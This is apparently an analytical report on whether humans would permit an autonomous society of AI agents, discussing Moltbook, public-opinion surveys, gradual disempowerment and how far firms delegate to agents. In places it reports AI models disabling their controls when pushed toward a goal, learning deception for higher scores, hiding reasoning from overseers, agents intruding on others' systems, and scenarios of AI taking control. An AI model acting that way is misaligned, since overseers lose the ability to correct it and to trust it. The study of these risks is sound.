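Lee and colleagues reviewed earlier simulations and experiments and judged that no existing system has all four properties. *Generative Agents*, a well-known simulation from 2023, had only 25 agents, which acted on their own but shared cooperative goals. *AgentSociety*, a later simulation, reached 10,000 agents and reproduced effects such as political polarisation, but its agents also had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. Agents in market experiments do have conflicting objectives, but often only two take part and they follow a set procedure.

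Two studies from 2026 that Lee and colleagues do not discuss do not change the judgement. Zhang and Shang's agents had separate interests, common rules and real discretion, but six agents are too few for a society, and even the 100 traders in *BazaarBench* interacted for only a month. Lai and colleagues strengthen the case that Moltbook's agents have different objectives, but they do not show how many of the agents make their own decisions or whether the agents form lasting relationships.

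These systems fall short of being societies mostly because they are too small and short-lived, which developers could change quickly. A larger version of Zhang and Shang's experiment that ran for years might have all four properties. Moltbook is much further from being an autonomous AI society. Owners choose the agents' purposes and can rewrite them, the operator makes the rules, and the agents depend on their owners' continued interest. Of 629 accounts that Li at first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the following days, and Li suggests that many were experiments their owners had abandoned.

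### Who permitted Moltbook

Schlicht launched Moltbook and thousands of owners each chose to send agents to it, so no single person or institution decided that the site should have a population of agents. When Wiz found the open database, its researchers contacted the site's maintainer, who closed the gaps within hours.

Public bodies did take notice. The OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) is an entry on the breach in an AI incident database, which only records events. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority warned about the security risks of OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents. According to PPC Land, the authority said that making software open source does not remove the duty to limit risks in advance. European data protection law gives regulators power over how people and companies handle personal information, which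 could cover a leak of email addresses, but it was not written to decide whether a population of agents may exist.

Neither the database entry nor the warning licensed Moltbook or ordered it to close. The 44-hour shutdown showed that the operator could stop the whole site, so a government with legal authority over the operator could have stopped it too. Moltbook was also international news, unlike the message board that OpenAI's test agents set up unnoticed. Any government that had that authority and left the site alone therefore permitted it by default. But Moltbook's population was delegated, meaning that its agents were people's bots, and officials who tolerate such a site might react very differently to agents that answered to nobody.

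Meta then bought the site. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the agreement on 10 March and said that Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) names Ben Parr as Schlicht's co-founder and reports that the companies did not disclose the price. Meta was interested in agents that work for people. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive quoted in The Decoder, valued Moltbook as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Within days Moltbook had new terms of service. Digital Today reports that they give agents no legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

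Some owners, by contrast, wanted their agents to be independent. Lai and colleagues interviewed one who hoped that his agent would "become independent", and another who said of his, "it doesn't serve me". Both were curious about what an agent might become if they did not decide in advance. The 11 interviewees were all men, most worked in technology, and the researchers had sought out owners of unusual agents, so we cannot infer from the interviews how common this wish is. But an agent needs only one willing owner to get started, and on Moltbook such owners did not have to persuade anyone else.

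## The case that humans will refuse

Some Moltbook owners may want independent agents, but they do not control the laws, the data centres or most of the money. The people who do would seem to have good reasons to prevent an autonomous AI society. The argument that they will refuse one has four premises:

1. Governments, companies and voters would lose by an AI population that serves itself.
2. They would notice one forming.
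3. They could stop it.
4. They would act in time.

The argument that humans will refuse assumes that no powerful group would gain from an autonomous AI society, that people would heed the signs of one forming, that they would act without delay, and that they could stop it. If the first assumption is wrong, a group that stood to gain might authorise the society openly. If the second or third is wrong, people would allow it by default. If the fourth is wrong, the society would exist without their permission.

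### What owners, governments and workers would lose

Suppose a firm pays $1,000 a month to run an agent that earns $5,000 writing software. If the agent kept the money and chose its own projects, the firm would be paying for a competitor. Most owners therefore have a reason to keep their agents working for them. So do the companies that sell agents, since few customers would buy a worker that might leave and keep its earnings. But some companies, such as cloud providers, would lose nothing, because they collect the same rent whether an agent works for an owner or for itself.

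Governments would lose revenue, because they tax people and companies, and an agent with no owner is neither, especially where exclusion laws deny AI systems legal personhood. A government could still tax the agent's customers or hosts, if it could find them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 6,594 Americans on how to pay for a programme to protect workers from AI-driven job losses. In the poll, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Neither tax would reach profits that agents kept for themselves.

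Security gives governments another reason to refuse. In 2026, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Officials could question or fine the companies behind those agents, but they might have nobody to hold responsible for a self-directed population. But governments also want AI because it gives them an advantage over rivals. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A government might put up with the lost taxes if it expected an autonomous population to make its country stronger.

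Workers already fear AI. In the same March survey, 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones appear, 72% that it would drive down wages for people like them, and 56% that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Delegated agents can cause all of these losses. Self-directed agents would make things worse for workers, because no human would receive the profits, leaving less to share with people who had lost their jobs. Voters could therefore reasonably oppose an AI society more than ordinary automation, but the survey doesn't show that they do.

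The premise is weakest for the AI companies, because some of their staff seem willing to give up control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want a superintelligent AI to rule humanity but saw no other possible outcome. Teslo also reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better futures. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. This is a rough impression, as Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams argues that his writings suggest otherwise. An all-powerful AI that rules people is different from a population of agents that governs itself, but anyone who would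 accept an AI ruler is unlikely to insist that every agent have an owner.

### The position that AI must not be fully autonomous

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, argue that humanity as a whole would lose if AI became fully autonomous. They distinguish three levels of autonomy. A level 1 system pursues objectives set by others, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight. A likely member of an autonomous AI society would fit this definition, although the scale does not cover who makes the rules for a population of AI systems.

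The most serious of the twelve arguments made by Adewumi and colleagues is that a system able to replace its goals might adopt one that is harmful to humanity. They cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable the controls on them when researchers pushed them hard towards a goal. Another argument, which applies directly to populations of agents, is that agents that deal with others only for their own ends might take as much energy as they could get, leaving less for people. They also worry that models learn to deceive when deception earns a higher score in training, and that attackers can corrupt training data.

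Several of the other arguments, including those about social bias, job losses and users' blind trust, apply equally to AI systems that have owners, so they support human oversight in general rather than a special ban on self-direction. The paper also cites a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023. But ChatGPT had just appeared, and AI use and press interest were both growing quickly, so the count is weak evidence of how dangerous any one system is.

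Adewumi and colleagues reply to six counterarguments. One is that people slow progress down, so removing them would speed it up. They answer that this would leave people redundant and without a sense of their own value. Others are that developers could make AI friendly from the start, or rely on laws and company safety frameworks. They reply that developers already attempt both, and that neither guarantees safety. Another is that agents might choose to cooperate with humans, to which they respond that an agent that can change its goals might later stop.

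The remaining two counterarguments are more philosophical. The first is that a truly autonomous AI would be ethical, because autonomy, for Kant, means acting on universal moral principles instead of desires. Adewumi and colleagues respond that humans are autonomous and often behave badly. A Kantian could answer that people are not acting autonomously when they behave badly. But a machine that chose its own goals might not be autonomous in Kant's sense either, so this answer would not make anyone safer. The last counterargument is that full autonomy is impossible, because an agent has no rational reason to abandon its final goal when doing so would defeat that goal. Adewumi and colleagues think that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and that experiments suggest models can change theirs.

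These replies show that nobody can guarantee the safety of fully autonomous AI, but not that the risk always outweighs the benefit. A reader who already accepts other risky technologies might want that argument too. The paper also gives people reasons to refuse but describes no mechanism for doing so, and it leaves developers and other stakeholders to decide how to oversee each system.

### What the public says it wants

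The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern more widely, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults since 2021. One item reads "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 58% agreed in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% of a sample of 1,099 in late 2024. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68.9% agreed in 2026.

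The increase is less certain than these numbers suggest. In 2024 the researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and only 57% supported the ban. The choice of sample changed the result by nine points, nearly as much as the rise since 2021. The percentages also count people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion, so the share of all adults who firmly want a ban is smaller.

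Support for AI rights has fallen. In 2021, 37% agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", according to the Sentience Institute, and Gault reports 31% for 2026. Before the 2021 results came out, the institute asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict them. The forecasters underestimated both the public's hostility to sentient AI and its sympathy, with median forecasts of 24% for the ban and 15% for legal rights, each less than half the actual figure.

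A ban on sentient AI would not necessarily prevent an autonomous AI society, because agents might direct themselves without feeling anything. An AIMS result more relevant to self-rule is that 85% of respondents in 2026 wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans, even though 63% thought AI deserved respect. Many people evidently think they can treat AI well without letting it govern itself.

In another survey, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. According to Teslo's summary in *Building an unpopular world* (2026), 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist at all. The last figure is the most relevant to an AI society. It suggests that about half of Americans would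 accept such agents on some terms or have not made up their minds.

Many people fear other humans more than they fear independent machines. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and 37% that it could end the human race. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 about a threat to human survival, but were much more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Someone who mainly fears powerful companies might even prefer agents that no company owned.

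Younger voters may be less attached to human control. An opinion column on Townhall, a conservative website, reports a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute. More than four in ten said they would support replacing human lawmakers with an advanced AI system that dictated public policy. The columnist was alarmed, but attributed the answer partly to frustration with politics and the cost of housing. In addition, all these surveys are American, and an AI society would need only one country willing to host it.

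### Whether people would notice

A large AI population needs computers, electricity and money, and the companies that supply them keep records. A population large enough to meet Lee and colleagues' definition of a society would therefore be hard to hide from the firms that hosted it.

But a regulator could know that a population of agents exists without knowing who directs it. Even OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand what their own test agents were doing, and they had far better access than any regulator would. Asking the agents might not help, because a model's written account of its reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, a problem that Adewumi and colleagues call "covert CoT".

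The public would have even more trouble telling whether a population of agents had become independent, and voters might disagree about it as they do about sentience. When Pauketat and colleagues asked a representative sample in 2024 whether sentient AI already existed, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were unsure. A ban on developing sentient AI would be too late if it already existed, and most respondents did not rule that out.

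The change might also look like ordinary progress. When Imagining the Digital Future (2026) canvassed experts around the world, 56% predicted that advanced AI would influence, guide or control a large share of decisions. If people get used to machines making most decisions for them, they may not notice when the machines stop working for anybody. Humans would probably notice an autonomous society eventually, but to notice it while it was forming, somebody would have to check regularly whether owners could still redirect their agents.

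### Whether people could stop it

Humans can stop most agent populations today, as the Moltbook shutdown showed. Capable agents need powerful computers, most of which are in data centres that governments can locate and inspect. An autonomous population would have to rent these computers from someone, at least at first.

Theft could weaken that control, as could dependence on the agents or their spread to more hosts. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole a superintelligent system while the companies were still developing it, the companies would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. They might still be able to switch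 the models off, but they would be too afraid of falling behind to do it, and so would have lost effective control.

Christiano also thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If that happens, humans could lose the ability to stop an AI population in less time than most legislatures take to pass a law. The claim that humans could stop one is therefore convincing for now, but may not stay true for long enough to matter.

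### Whether people would act in time

Most Americans say they want AI companies to go more slowly. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | Sample | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Pace of AI use | 59% too quick |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
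| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Whether to stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Pace of AI progress | 71% too quick |

The wording probably accounts for much of the gap between Quinnipiac and CBS. Quinnipiac asked about a pause until the systems' safety was evaluated, which is easier to support than an unexplained halt. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found a similar effect in surveys of general attitudes, where many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. But every survey Roser examined found more negative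 views than positive.

Opposition has not yet produced a slowdown. The Trump administration rejected one even after Amodei and others in the industry had called for it. One reason may be that few people vote on the issue. Blue Rose Research found early in 2026 that Americans ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by October more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the November survey that Teslo describes, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but a real ban would require them to give up services they use and accept the economic costs.

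Party differences make action harder but not impossible. In the October poll by The Economist and YouGov, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. When CBS asked what companies should do, only 41% of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop. Some voters apparently think AI is advancing too quickly but do not want anyone to slow it down.

Experts disagree about how soon there might be an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-improvement of AI that would leave it more competent than any human expert. In a discussion on 27 November 2026, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Kokotajlo also expects that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control to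 AI systems with harmful goals within a couple of years.

Neither figure is a forecast of whether humans would permit an autonomous AI society. Kokotajlo's prediction is about humans failing to prevent one, not permitting it. If it is right, the case for refusal could fail simply because humans run out of time, even if nearly everyone wanted to refuse. Erdil's longer timeline allows more time for laws and public pressure, but also for people to come to depend on AI agents.

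### Human cloning and Bitcoin

Human cloning is a radical technology that many governments have refused to allow. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings, and dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning. States failed to agree on a worldwide treaty because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Still, nobody is known to have cloned a person.

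The bans on cloning were easier to maintain because cloning was inefficient and dangerous, with Dolly the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few people wanted to use it. Authorities may also fail to notice when someone violates a ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, another step that most scientists considered off limits. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

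Bitcoin spread without anyone's permission. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched the digital currency in January 2009, and anyone with a computer could run the software. In 2021, China banned Bitcoin mining, the computing work that maintains the currency's records and earns new coins. The network lost about half its computing power but recovered within months, largely because miners moved to other countries. Most other governments chose to tax and regulate the currency instead. By January 2024, many voters and financial firms owned some, and US regulators moved from tolerating it to explicitly approving investment funds that hold it directly.

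People feel about an autonomous AI society much as they do about human cloning. Large majorities reject AI rights and want humans in charge, and no big industry depends on agents being independent. People would also give up little by refusing. Infertile couples had treatments other than cloning, and people who want software written or groceries ordered can use agents that answer to an owner. Bitcoin was different because many of its early users wanted it for its independence from banks and governments.

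An AI society could spread more like Bitcoin than like human cloning. People can copy software across borders in seconds, whereas a clone needs a clinic, a mother and nine months of pregnancy. A cloned child born in one country would not defeat a ban in another, but agents hosted in one country could trade everywhere. Lawmakers would also find it harder to define what they were banning. A cloning law can forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb, but a delegated population could become autonomous gradually, with no equivalent act to forbid. Owners, hosts or customers may also be making money at each step.

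An AI society would be easier to stop than Bitcoin but harder to stop than human cloning, because of the computing it needs. Bitcoin can survive on a small fraction of its present machines, because the software makes mining easier when miners leave. A population of capable agents would slow down or stop without a lot of hardware, so data centres could serve as a point of control, much as fertility clinics do for cloning. This control will weaken if people can run capable models on their own computers.

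A laboratory that asked for permission to found an independent AI society would therefore probably be refused, as would a clinic that asked to clone a child. But such a society could form without anyone asking for permission. A market of shopping agents could become independent gradually, the way Bitcoin became established, and by the time a government considered closing it, the agents' customers and hosts might be lobbying to keep it open.

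## The case that competition and delegation will produce one anyway

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their own societies through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI in place of a person. No AI system would have to seek power or disobey anyone. Each firm, government office or household that made the switch would get something cheaper or better, and nobody would have chosen the overall result. If the argument is right, humans might lose control of a market of AI agents even if most people would have voted against it.

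Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote, buy and choose, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Economies, states and cultures already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively.
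5. A loss of influence in one domain makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses continue, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of this rests on the idea that people have influence because others need their work.

### Why economies, states and cultures have needed people

Factory owners have had to hire people to make their goods. Workers can quit or strike, and their spending gives other firms a reason to make what they want. Machines have replaced workers before, but those workers could move to jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could eventually do nearly all of those jobs too. Wages would then shrink, and firms would earn more by selling to governments, other firms or the machines' owners than to workers.

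Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, and officials can block a ruler's order by refusing to carry it out. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens because they can pay soldiers and officials without taxing most people, and many of them allow citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for several decades. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and courts, and a government with AI systems in those jobs might not need its citizens at all.

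Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. A critic of the paper accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI would remove this limit. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and passed ideas among themselves, a belief could spread even though it harmed the people who adopted it. Firms already make money from apps that keep people scrolling longer than they would like, and AI would make such apps more effective.

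People would still have votes and money, but these would give them less influence. Strikes don't work when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and boycotts do little when the boycotters were never important customers.

### How losses in one domain weaken the others

Suppose a large employer replaces most of its staff with AI. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them lobbying against a tax on automation. The government hesitates to impose the tax because AI companies now provide much of its revenue. The former staff have less money to give to political campaigns, and they get their news from systems that the AI companies run. People normally use the law to restrain companies, and public opinion to change the law. In this case they would be losing influence over companies, the law and public opinion at the same time, which is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could simply notice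 the problem and stop it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible because people have often fought over new technology. Jedlička thinks people may react to powerful AI before it arrives, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. This reaction could cause a sudden break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", and change the direction of AI development.

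Jedlička's view has some historical support. Nineteenth-century factory workers formed unions and eventually won the vote and shorter hours. But they won partly because the factories could not run without them, an advantage AI would take away. If people are going to resist, they would do better to start while employers and governments still need them.

### Two firms with the same agents

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose out to those that give it up. An invented example shows how this could happen and when it would not.

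Alder and Birch both buy spare parts for garages, and each handles 50,000 orders a month. They use the same AI agents, which cost 50 cents an order. At Alder, a person who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each order before the agent may buy, which adds $2. Birch lets its agents buy without asking. The agents make a mistake in one order out of 200, and a mistake costs the firm $100 on average. Alder's reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. Each firm adds 40 cents of profit per order to its costs. The table also includes two other ways of running the business.

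| Per order | Alder: reviews every order | Birch: reviews none | Reviews the riskiest tenth | Glances at every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Human review | $2.00 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| Mistakes | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Total cost | $2.60 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $1.07 |
| Price | $3.00 | $1.40 | $1.30 | $1.47 |

Birch is also faster. Its agents buy within seconds at any hour, while Alder's reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, so an order that arrives at five on Friday waits 64 hours. If a tenth of Alder's remaining customers move to Birch each month, Alder's share of the market falls from 50% to 14% in a year and to 4% in two. Human oversight declines because the garages want cheap parts quickly, even though nobody at Birch set out to end it.

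The result depends on how much mistakes cost. Alder's reviews would pay for themselves if the average mistake cost the firm more than $500, as it might with aircraft parts. Even when mistakes are cheap, a firm that reviews only the riskiest tenth of orders can undercut Birch by 10 cents if those orders contain three quarters of the mistakes. Competition therefore pushes firms to drop only the human checks that cost them more than they save.

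A firm counts only its own losses. Suppose each mistake also costs other people $2,900 on average, because a car with the wrong brake part may crash. Alder's reviews would then prevent $12 of harm per order for $2, and even the safest orders would be worth checking. Alder would still lose its customers, because most of the benefit would go to people who buy nothing from it.

A government could require human review of every order at both firms. Birch's costs would rise to $2.60 per order, and Alder would stop losing customers over price and speed. Garages would pay $1.60 more per order than Birch used to charge, or $160,000 a month across the market. But a foreign supplier not bound by the law could still sell at $1.40. Birch might also obey the rule in name only, by having someone glance at each order for six seconds and approve it. If these reviewers catch nothing, Birch has complied at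 a cost of 7 cents per order, and its price is $1.53 below Alder's. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test the reviewers, for example by slipping in bad orders and counting how many the reviewers caught.

Firms do find that oversight slows them down. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 senior executives surveyed said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. We can't tell from the survey how many of those delays prevented something worse.

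### From lost influence to a society of AI agents

After Birch stops reviewing orders, its owners still tell the agents what to buy, collect the profit and can switch the agents off. People have lost influence over individual purchases, but the agents have not begun to direct themselves. Likewise, gradual disempowerment could leave most people with almost no influence without any AI society forming. A few owners of AI companies might gain what everyone else lost, or power might rest with companies and government departments that no individual, human or AI, really directs.

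An autonomous AI society would also require agents to deal mainly with one another, control their own money and computing, choose their own goals and make their own rules. Competition could bring about the first of these changes. Birch's agents buy from suppliers' agents, which buy from manufacturers' agents, and at each stage a firm saves money by leaving people out. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a "production web", in which automated companies trade with one another and serve human needs less and less. The web would be a delegated population if shareholders could still redirect the companies, however little those shareholders understood of the trade.

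It is much harder to see why competition would give agents money of their own. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI systems that own themselves, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an owner can compete just as well by letting agents make as much money as possible without oversight, then taking the proceeds. If Birch let its agents keep 20 cents an order, its cost per order would rise from $1.00 to $1.20, and a rival whose agents kept nothing could undercut it. So the pressure that removes human reviewers also discourages owners from letting agents keep money, unless agents work better when they own something.

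An agent with no owner might have one advantage, since it would not need to earn Birch's 40 cents of profit for anyone. But charities and cooperatives have the same advantage over ordinary firms, and they have not taken over most markets, partly because they struggle to raise money from investors. It is also unclear whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs.

Agents could become independent in other ways. Owners might grant them independence out of sympathy, which the critic thinks is possible as people deploy more AI systems and come to empathise with them. Courts or legislatures might let AI systems hold property. Some owners might lose track of agents that were still earning money. Heavy delegation would make all of these more likely, because firms would know less about what their agents were doing, and people who deal with agents all day may be more willing to give them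 rights.

If regulators could have made owners take back control at any of these stages but knowingly did nothing, they would have allowed the resulting society to form.

### Whether owners would keep control

The critic's main objection is that people would still own companies, land and computers even if they earned no wages, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. AI agents that earned wages might not earn much, because anyone could make more copies of them and drive their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. The critic accepts that most people might lose power to a small number of owners. But the critic thinks it is only about a tenth as likely that everyone would lose power while AI does what its owners want as that AI would lead to extreme concentration of power or to a catastrophe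 caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Kulveit points out in a reply in the comments that it is hard to invest across a whole economy while technology is transforming it, and that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. People who live on investments instead of wages therefore depend more on a state that needs them less. Kulveit adds that organisations can collect money in a person's name without giving that person much say. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its medieval predecessors raised money for the king to spend. Today the king has almost no influence over the taxes or how they are spent.

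Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to those who resisted. This counts against the idea that owners would lose control without noticing. Parliament also needed its own money and soldiers to take power from the kings, and agents that depended on their owners for electricity would have neither.

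Owners are therefore likely to keep control for longer than the public does. That makes an autonomous AI society less likely, but it is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. It also means that a small group of owners would decide whether to allow such a society, and only one of them would have to be willing.

### Whether the law could require human decisions

Kulveit and colleagues call laws that require human oversight "stopgaps" because the laws don't remove the incentive to replace people. As AI systems improved, a human decision would cost more relative to an AI decision, and companies would lobby harder against the requirement.

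However, some requirements of this kind have lasted a long time. Large airliners still fly with two pilots, although software does much of the flying and airlines would save money with one. Plane crashes attract attention, pilots have strong unions, and most countries apply similar standards, so an airline gains little by moving abroad. A rule about spare parts would have few of these advantages. The law is more likely to preserve human decisions where mistakes are dramatic than where agents make millions of small mistakes.

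A person who approves a decision may have had little part in making it. Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), describes a recruiter who picks from a shortlist drawn up by an AI system. The recruiter has the final say but never sees the applicants the system left out. A law requiring a human to sign every contract might not prevent this unless it also required someone to look at what the system had rejected.

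### Whether aligned AI could help people coordinate

AI is aligned, in the ordinary sense, if it does what its developers and users want. The critic argues that people with aligned AI would have truthful, very capable advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. The change would also be slow enough for people to respond as problems appeared. The critic even thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

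Kulveit argues that a government department's AI would probably be aligned with the department, and a company's AI with the company. A citizen with a loyal AI adviser would still face institutions whose own AI advisers had far more computing power. If government AI systems served a president personally instead, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. Kulveit also doubts that people would reliably want to resist, because culture shapes what they want. For example, anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence some of the richest people in the world.

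The critic gives another reason for doubt while trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. Two countries can't trust each other's AI systems to honour an agreement until each has inspected how the other's systems were built. Neither will allow that if it fears that the inspecting AI will send its secrets back to the other country. Companies might also find that customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. The critic still thinks that people would probably manage to coordinate, and that rulers in particular would want to hear the truth.

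Good advice would help people see where their decisions were leading, but it would not be enough by itself to change those decisions. Alder's managers know why they are losing customers, and Birch's may agree that a human should check every order. Neither company can afford those checks unless the other has to make them too. Aligned AI would be most useful in getting both companies and the foreign supplier to accept a common rule.

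### How much organisations have delegated

Surveys show that many organisations let agents act alone on some tasks, but few trust them with everything. In July 2025, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes, according to a survey of 603 leaders reported by Fortune (2025). In December 2026, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covered a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, in which 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start payments, and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts. The questions differ too much for the surveys to show how fast delegation has grown.

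Other survey results seem to conflict. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. Yet *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that all the wholesale firms surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take actions. Differences between the industries surveyed may explain part of the gap. Counting firms rather than decisions may also contribute, because a firm that lets one agent reorder printer paper unsupervised can report that it lets agents act without sign-off. A Dynatrace survey cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) asked about decisions and found that humans verify 69% of those made by agents. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, and an automation company co-sponsored the research that Fortune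 reported, so both companies had a commercial interest in the subject.

Evidence about particular systems is more informative. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 agent systems in live or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Developers gave up some capability to keep the agents controllable, mainly because they could not rely on them to behave consistently. About 93% of the systems served people and the rest served other software, whereas most agents in a production web would work for other agents. The data date from April to November 2025, and developers may have loosened these limits since. But in the EY survey from December 2026, 55% of respondents still put reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deploying agents.

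Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that ran on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these judgements with incomplete information about its customers' systems. Among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, new users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had stopped approving every action and instead stepped in when they thought it mattered.

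Delegation can also decrease. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that in July 2026, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month is probably partly due to a change in who answered, but it could also reflect the kind of resistance that Jedlička expects.

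The EY survey suggests that better controls lead firms to delegate more. Among the 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. This complicates the claim that competition favours firms with less oversight, since a firm that can catch and reverse mistakes can safely hand over more work. Successful oversight would then also speed up the delegation that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

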